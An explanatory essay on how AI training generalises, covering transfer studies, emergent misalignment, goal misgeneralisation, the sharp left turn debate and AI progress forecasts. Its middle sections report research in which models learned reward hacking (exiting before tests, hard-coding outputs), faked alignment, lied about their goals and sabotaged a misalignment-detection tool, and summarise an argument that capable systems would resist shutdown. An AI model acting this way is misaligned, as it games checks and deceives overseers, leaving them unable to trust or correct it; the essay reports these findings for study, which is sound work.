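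Developers have also reported broad gains. Lambert quotes OpenAI's claim that deliberative alignment, a method of training models to reason about safety policies, produces "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios". But OpenAI trained on safety directly, using a language model to grade how well the answers applied the policies. The result shows that developers can extend reinforcement learning to a field where answers can't be checked exactly, which is progress on Toner's question about grading.

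Toner finds the same ambiguity in Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes up the results. OpenAI said it trained the model with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Outsiders could not tell whether this took a huge amount of training, or only a little because earlier training on mathematics and code helped the model learn quickly.

### Comparisons with people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is much less confident. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published in November 2025, he says current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He wanted to explain why models do so well on difficult tests but make absurd mistakes, such as introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then restoring the first while fixing the second. One of his explanations is that developers choose training problems with the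 published tests in mind. If the skills models learn this way carry over poorly to other work, test scores will rise faster than usefulness.

Sutskever compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, both expect the second student to have the better career, but Sutskever attributes this to talent the student had before practising. The comparison shows, as Chollet also argued, that a high score after huge amounts of practice is weak evidence of talent, but it does not show that the practice harmed the first student.

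People need far less experience than AI systems to learn some skills. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 hours of supervised driving that its author needed for a licence in Florida with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Evolution may have prepared people for driving by giving them good vision. Sutskever argues that it cannot have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent, and infers that people have a better general way of learning. This is plausible, but people might also be reusing abilities that evolved for other purposes. Sutskever declined to describe the learning principle he has in mind.

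Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he says that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". He argues that the usual training procedure finds a solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works elsewhere. When a network does generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting the design until it did. Patel objects that language models have progressed from simple arithmetic to Olympiad problems. Sutton answers that nobody knows what those models had already been trained on, and that if a problem has only one solution, finding it is not generalisation.

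Sutton is right that unknown training data make language models poor subjects for an experiment, but his claim about transfer is too strong. Yosinski and colleagues knew exactly what their image networks had trained on and still measured a gain from training on other classes. Hu and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved performance on code. Sutton's claim about the training procedure is also disputed. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models, the procedure tends to produce small weights among all the solutions that fit, though this does not guarantee a good result on a new task.

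### Specialisation and the demand for data

By 2026 some critics thought the models were becoming more specialised. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months, convinced that language models generalise poorly. He argues that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into problems that can be graded. Even when a developer records an expert doing a job well, nobody knows whether other ways of doing it would have been good or bad. Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion collecting data for particular kinds of work.

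Ho is starting a business that sells such data, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion. He cites a success rate of about 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol on complex bioinformatics analyses. That figure shows that the tasks are hard for the model, but without scores for earlier models or human specialists, it does not show whether training on mathematics and code helped.

Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks that models keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He attributes this to code having clear rewards that other work lacks, and regards the breadth of earlier models as a side effect of pretraining on varied text. His view is consistent with the losses that Hu and colleagues measured. But Hunt is only about 40% confident, and uneven improvement could also come from how developers divide training between subjects.

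Toner's own guess lies between Lambert's optimism and these doubts. She expects developers to find automatic checks for some more subjects, though these subjects would still be a small share of what people want AI to do. Models trained on them would then need only hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples to do excellent work in many others. She does not know how much each set could cover. One set might be enough to train a personal assistant, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

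The studies by Hu and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues do not test this guess, because they measured performance in a new field without first training the model in it. Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments have the same gap. A researcher could test the guess by training a base model and a version with extra mathematics and code on the same few hundred legal problems, with lawyers grading the answers. If the second version learned faster, the extra training would have helped with legal work, even if that version's legal answers had been no better at the start.

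## When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Training a model on one task can change both its skill at other tasks and its conduct on them, including whether it tries to help the user at all. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, the user asked for ordinary Python code, and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

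The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to the press release Nature issued when it published the study in January 2026. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. One answer suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary loss of safety training because such a model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes.

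Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, neither of which became broadly misaligned. One learned secure answers to the same requests. The other learned the same insecure answers, but the user now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the answers imply bad intentions, as they do when the flaws are hidden from the user.

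The teaching control was later found to produce some misalignment too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when they added a note saying the questions were for preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With GPT-4o, only 0.3% were.

Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by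 people, however, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

The 20% rate in the original experiment depends on the questions asked, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

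### Cheating on coding tests

In these experiments, researchers deliberately chose the bad answers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary development, in which a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on code. This cheating is called reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing the task the developer intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes two typical tricks in a similar experiment. A program can exit before the tests run, or detect the test inputs and return the expected outputs.

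The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the Anthropic study. The researchers took a pretrained model, hinted at ways to game its rewards, and trained it on real coding tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to deceive. When a user asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to help people. When researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

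After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the misalignment.

The severity varies between experiments. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, and found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. The two companies used different models and training, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

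Anthropic greatly reduced the misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. Strict warnings against hacking increased it. A likely explanation is that when a model cheats despite a warning, the reward reinforces disobedience as well as cheating. If the instructions allow cheating, the model can cheat without disobeying the developer. Anthropic says it uses the technique when training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that it fails to detect.

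Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the same idea to supervised fine-tuning. They changed the training prompts to ask for code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs, and the model was then less likely to learn writing such code as a general habit. The prompts that produced the most bad behaviour before training worked best.

The protection is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction to do so but to help honestly with everything else. When they later repeated that instruction, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The lower figure is probably more relevant to Anthropic's method, which uses reinforcement learning and so also trains a model on its own attempts.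 The permission may also have to accompany the task. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that training on about 56,000 invented documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the misalignment.

Developers can also teach cheating by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models learned reward hacking even when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained it. Reinforcement learning then made the hacking more common and spread it to other kinds of problems.

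### Characters learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text.

1. They gave the same questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and recorded how active each of 2.1 million features was.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
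3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it would cause misaligned answers.
4. They weakened the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misaligned answers would stop.

Ten features could increase or reduce the behaviour. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four open models. By strengthening a single feature, they got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time from a previously well-behaved model. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

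These results support the view that a model learns to portray many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes an unpleasant one more likely to appear. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment in a reasoning model just by rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so the model had probably learned most of the character already.

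Even harmless examples can train a model to take on a harmful character. In a later paper, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with ordinary examples. The trained model normally gave its name as ChatGPT, but when a prompt used the unusual format, it sometimes gave its name as Hitler and produced misaligned answers to other questions. The 90 answers could have this effect without being harmful because together they identified a person about whom the model had already learned a great deal.

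The experiments on features leave open why fine-tuning strengthens a general character when a narrower change would fit the examples just as well.

### Keeping the skill and changing the goal

A learner can also go wrong when its examples and rewards are correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using agents that learned to play simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

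When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that had lost its skill would have died or got stuck. To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 trials, so its goal was apparently to move right, not to reach the wall.

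In another game, keys open chests and only opening a chest earns a reward. An agent trained where keys were scarce learned to collect as many as possible. Given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather keys it could never use.

### How training picks one rule

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal. In the coding experiment, the examples were bad, and the model copied them accurately but also behaved badly elsewhere. Both can happen because several rules fit the training examples, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward when the coin is always on the right. The insecure code fits both "put flaws in Python programs" and "harm the user".

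A language model can learn the narrower rule. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes work that avoided the broad effect by penalising the model during fine-tuning for departing too far from its original answers. Without such a penalty, the broad rule seems easier to learn, according to an argument from earlier research reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). The model's earlier training also influences the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

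More varied training examples can keep a model from learning the wrong rule. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

The same remedy, adding ordinary examples, is less reliable for language models because it may only restrict the bad behaviour to certain situations. If most of the training data consist of helpful conversations, the rule "always harm the user" no longer fits the data, but "harm the user when the request looks like a coding task" still does. Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern when they added reminders of the bad examples to their test questions.

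| Training of GPT-4o | Reminder in the test | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | One question mentions a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
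| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Training on helpful conversations afterwards worked far better than mixing them in, though it did not remove the effect completely. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress misalignment, but they tested without such reminders. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that misalignment disappeared after a few good examples, but traced most of this to a difference in the length of the answers. It describes the whole phenomenon as more brittle than earlier work suggests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) offers some support, since only one of six models became clearly misaligned when half of its fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, but it did not use reminders either.

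### Whether abilities or good aims generalise further

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made the much larger claim that once an AI system's abilities extend far beyond its training, its good behaviour will not extend with them. He calls this moment the sharp left turn.

1. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training on almost any of them pushes a system towards general competence.
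2. Competence can serve almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes the system towards the goal its developers want.
3. Good behaviour in training may therefore depend on habits that only work in familiar situations.
4. A more capable system will have reasons to abandon some of those habits. For example, it cannot achieve its goal if people shut it down.

His main analogy is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. They acquired hunger and sexual desire, which helped their ancestors survive and reproduce in the surroundings they lived in. People later became intelligent enough to understand evolution, but they did not make leaving descendants their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without conceiving. The analogy illustrates how a system can become more capable without adopting the purpose it was selected for. But it is a single case, and Soares acknowledges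 that developers, unlike evolution, can foresee problems and adjust their training.

In 2024 Beren Millidge argued that good aims are likely to generalise further than abilities. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, as a diner can recognise a good meal without being able to cook one. Pretraining text also contains an enormous amount about what people value, whereas a system may need practice or experiments to gain a new ability. On this view, a model could identify an action as wrong in a situation where it was not yet competent to act.

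The two sides partly mean different things by "good aims". Soares accepts that a model can learn to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions. He does not see this as evidence against his view, because a system can know what people value without pursuing it. Millidge therefore also needs to show that training can easily make a model base its choices on what it knows about human values. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the system acts on its own and how much people supervise it.

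CoinRun supports Soares's claim that a system can keep its abilities but lose its good aims when conditions change. But that agent had no pretraining on human writing, and nothing suggests that it ever represented the coin as its goal. The language-model experiments also give him some support, since training on 6,000 examples undid much of a developer's work on good conduct. But they also show that bad character can generalise very widely from a few thousand examples, so good character might too.

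Attempts to achieve this have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a similar method affected behaviour in situations close to the training examples and made little difference in more realistic tests.

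None of these experiments tests Soares's main prediction, because none involves a system whose abilities suddenly expand far beyond its training. In a comment on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an optimist argues that abilities will probably keep growing fairly smoothly, so developers can correct problems in each generation of models. The reply is that the absence of a sharp turn so far does not mean one will never come. Soares wrote that he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without such a turn, but he did not specify the levels, so nobody can check whether current models have passed them.

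## What forecasts of AI progress assume about transfer

Forecasts of AI progress that give dates are easier to check than Soares's prediction. Many start from software, where programs can check the answers and researchers have several years of measurements. To derive a date for law or management from these measurements, a forecaster has to assume how progress in software relates to progress in other work.

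The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose AI systems complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, but in another field they complete half of the tasks only when those tasks take one hour. These lengths are the systems' 50% time horizons in the two fields. The second horizon has to double four times to reach 16 hours, which takes 16 months if it doubles every 4 months and 32 months if it doubles every 8.

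A forecaster who knows only that the software horizon doubles every 4 months has no basis for choosing between these dates. Training on software might directly make systems better at the other work. Developers might instead train on the other work separately and progress just as fast without any transfer. Or systems that are good at software might speed up AI research, and researchers might then find methods that help in every field. Suppose the second horizon doubles every 8 months for the first 16 months, and then every 4 months once automated research speeds up progress. It reaches 4 hours after 16 months and 16 hours after 24.

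### Many benchmarks in one number

One way to avoid relying on software alone is to measure general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the following formula matches the published scores as closely as possible:

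score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives a model with a capability of 150 a score of 73%, and a model at 130 a score of 27%. Epoch chose units that put GPT-5 at 150. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take. But two models with the same index value may have very different strengths, because the index measures only overall capability.

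A single number summarises a model's ability reasonably well because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores among dozens of public models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted better than one. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor across 591 models, but left open whether it reflected something like intelligence or only how much the models had been taught.

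Their doubt matters for forecasts because scores in different subjects can rise together without any transfer. Suppose three companies spend 1, 2 and 4 units on mathematics training and the same amounts on legal training. Each doubling of spending on a subject adds 10 points in that subject and nothing in the other. The models score 40, 50 and 60 in mathematics and 30, 40 and 50 in law. The scores are perfectly correlated, yet a company that doubled only its mathematics budget would gain nothing in law. Real developers also train on many subjects at once, and those with more money usually spend more on all of them. Testing whether mathematics training helps with law requires varying the mathematics training alone. The controlled studies with small models took this approach and found mixed results.

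Forecasters nevertheless convert the index into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes the usual rule that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so the rule implies that the horizon doubles every 4 months. Using a similar method, Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The rule describes a pattern in past models, so if a developer raised a model's score mainly by improving its mathematics, the software horizon might not rise with it.

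### METR's time horizons

The time horizons come mostly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how the horizons are calculated.

1. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
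2. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success as a function of the logarithm of the human time.
3. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

On METR's tasks, a typical model's odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time task length doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour will therefore succeed at about 23% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes. These lengths are the time people need for the tasks, not how long a model can keep working. A model might finish a one-hour task in three minutes, or work on it for a day and still fail.

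Kwa, West and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts about 110 minutes. They found that the best models' 50% time horizon, as this measure is called, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

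METR tests AI on over a hundred software tasks and presents the results as a measure of software work. Readers often draw broader conclusions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting the chart and suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. This assumes that AI's progress in other knowledge work will follow its progress in software, which the chart does not test.

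METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving system.

| Kind of task | Horizon in early to mid 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
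| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The results for computer use look like the invented example with a 4-month doubling time in both fields. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at that rate computer use would be about two years behind software. The cause of the gap may be fairly superficial, since the designers of one benchmark attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Self-driving is closer to the pessimistic case. At one doubling every 20 months, a field would need 80 months to go from one hour to 16 hours.

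Neither similar doubling times nor correlated scores show that training in one field caused the gains in another. This may not matter to someone forecasting a date, who needs only the rate. But if the rate depends on separate training in each field, it will continue only where developers can keep finding suitable problems and data. METR noted that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It also noted that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in the benchmarks. The comparison of doubling times therefore leaves out much of the work for which the assumption is most doubtful.

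In some fields, a time horizon may not be meaningful. METR found that models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, because a longer video does not necessarily require more steps of reasoning. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. If the length of a task hardly affects its difficulty, extrapolating the time horizon predicts little about what a model will be able to do.

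METR's newer tests include work that calls for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the measurements to public models released since. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account from MIT Technology Review, they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. These tests compare levels of ability, so they don't show whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding or at the same rate from a lower starting point, which is the difference between 16 months and 32 in the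 invented example.

### Measurements from real work

Companies can also record how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) succeed at the work their staff give them. A November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimates for the company's own research.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
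| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. The figures could be somewhat misleading if researchers changed which tasks they gave agents as the agents improved.

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Even within one company's research, the success rate on one kind of task was a poor guide to the rate on another. The lowest rate was for a kind of programming, so the variation isn't simply a difference between coding and other work.

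Naam uses the 80% horizon instead and is much less optimistic. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters derive from the capabilities index are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected some gap, because it timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

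A constant gap would push back a forecast's dates without changing its direction. Naam accepts that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or 28 months at one doubling every 4 months. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predicted. This is compatible with the large gains in OpenAI's table. An agent may get much better at long tasks while still failing one short task in five, perhaps because it misunderstands what the researcher wanted. The gains at 50% may be more useful for work that people can check and repeat, but even an 80% success rate is too low for work that nobody will check.

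All these records come from AI companies. They can show how well benchmark scores predict performance on real research tasks, but not whether agents that have improved at research have also improved at law or nursing.

### Research as a substitute for transfer

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies less than one might expect on direct transfer from coding to other work. Its model begins with automated coding, which lets an AI company run more experiments. Next comes a system that can do all of AI research, including choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste. Such systems then develop others that match top experts at nearly all work done on a computer. The group assumes that research taste improves with more training and that automated researchers will find ways to learn law or medicine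 faster than people have.

Kokotajlo's group revised its dates after METR published a study of Anthropic in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting the "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in ability driven by AI research on AI, in 2027. METR's study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and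 attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

The public cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also acknowledges that the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, which could make it overstate the acceleration, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. There could also be errors in the other direction, for example if further automation of research speeds progress up again.

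Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working for progress to double. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If each used to supply half the progress and compute still grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
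2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine.
3. As researchers use up the easy discoveries, the same rate of progress takes still more labour, so the figure today may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra found the agreement with her result striking, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Her result also depends heavily on the acceleration she starts with. Under the same assumptions in steps 1 and 2, an acceleration of 1.3 requires about 2.6 times the labour, and an acceleration of 3 requires 25 times.

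If a faster researcher builds a better model and that model speeds up research again, the gains compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that gains transfer within AI research, so that models get better at choosing experiments and interpreting unclear results as well as at verifiable work such as coding. The evaluation designs that METR's staff rejected are an example of research that had not kept up with verifiable work.

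Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, analyses how such a bottleneck limits the effect of faster coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa gives this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The limit no longer holds if AI speeds up the other work too, or if researchers can usefully replace some of their thinking with extra experiments.

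Naam doubts that the measured acceleration is mainly caused by AI improving AI. He points out that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but this does not directly contradict the analysis, since companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. METR's estimate of AI's share relies largely on redacted evidence, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

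Some people who accept the loop still think the latest forecasts overestimate the pace of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project considers it more likely than not. He would be surprised if nothing close to such a system had appeared by the end of 2028, unless people acted to slow development.

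### Dates for different events

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts), published much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

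Much of the difference from 2027 may come from the definition. The institute asked about AI that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. AI could meet that standard in software decades before it does in the last occupation, so the date depends on the slowest field. If automated research spreads gains to every field, the slowest should not be far behind software, as Kokotajlo's group would expect. If each occupation needs its own data and grading method, the delay could be long.

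Readers cannot tell from the survey medians which of these the panellists believed. An expert might expect weak transfer, a slowdown in computing, or regulation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a good reason to move the panel's benchmark forecasts earlier, but a weaker one to move the AGI date by the same amount, because benchmarks contain a lot of the kind of work AI learns quickly.

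### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, argued about the same issue in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that general ability might depend on a few deep insights, and that a small project that found them could improve its own AI until it overtook the rest of the world. His favourite evidence was that people build rockets and chimpanzees don't, even though their brains are broadly similar and evolution had little time to change them.

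Hanson replied that powerful systems consist mostly of a large stock of specific content, such as facts, tools and ways of doing particular jobs. Many people produce this content and trade or copy it, so he expected progress to come from the whole economy and not from one project. He admired Cyc, an attempt to enter everyday knowledge by hand that resembled the general database McCarthy wanted. Chimpanzees don't build rockets, but they also lack language and the knowledge that people pass on, so Hanson could attribute much of the difference to accumulated content.

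Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. It learned Go without any human games, and after three days of self-play it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple design had surpassed everything people had learned about Go over centuries. Hanson answered that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that a limited number of such tools had never been enough to produce anything close to general intelligence.

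Hanson seems right about what the result could show. A program can generate as much experience of Go as it needs by playing itself, but it cannot generate hospital patients this way. The result is therefore weak evidence about fields where the experience has to come from outside the program.

Language models give support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One simple training objective and broadly similar networks work for hundreds of tasks, as Yudkowsky might have hoped. But the models need an enormous amount of human-written text, which is content in Hanson's sense, and several companies have built models of similar ability instead of one project pulling far ahead. Andrew Ho's forecast of heavy spending on specialised data in effect assumes that Hanson's view is right.

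For forecasts, the disagreement is about what automated researchers could discover. If AI lacks only a few insights, thousands of these researchers might find them in a year, and abilities in many fields would rise together. Faster thinking would help less if AI mostly lacks knowledge specific to each field, because the researchers would still have to obtain records of legal negotiations or wait for the results of medical trials.

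### How earlier forecasts fared

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many predictions to see whether AI researchers had always been too optimistic. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and attributes it partly to an assumption about transfer. Some early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intelligence, which could then be applied to other tasks. Chess programs eventually beat the world champion, but their methods did not lead to general intelligence.

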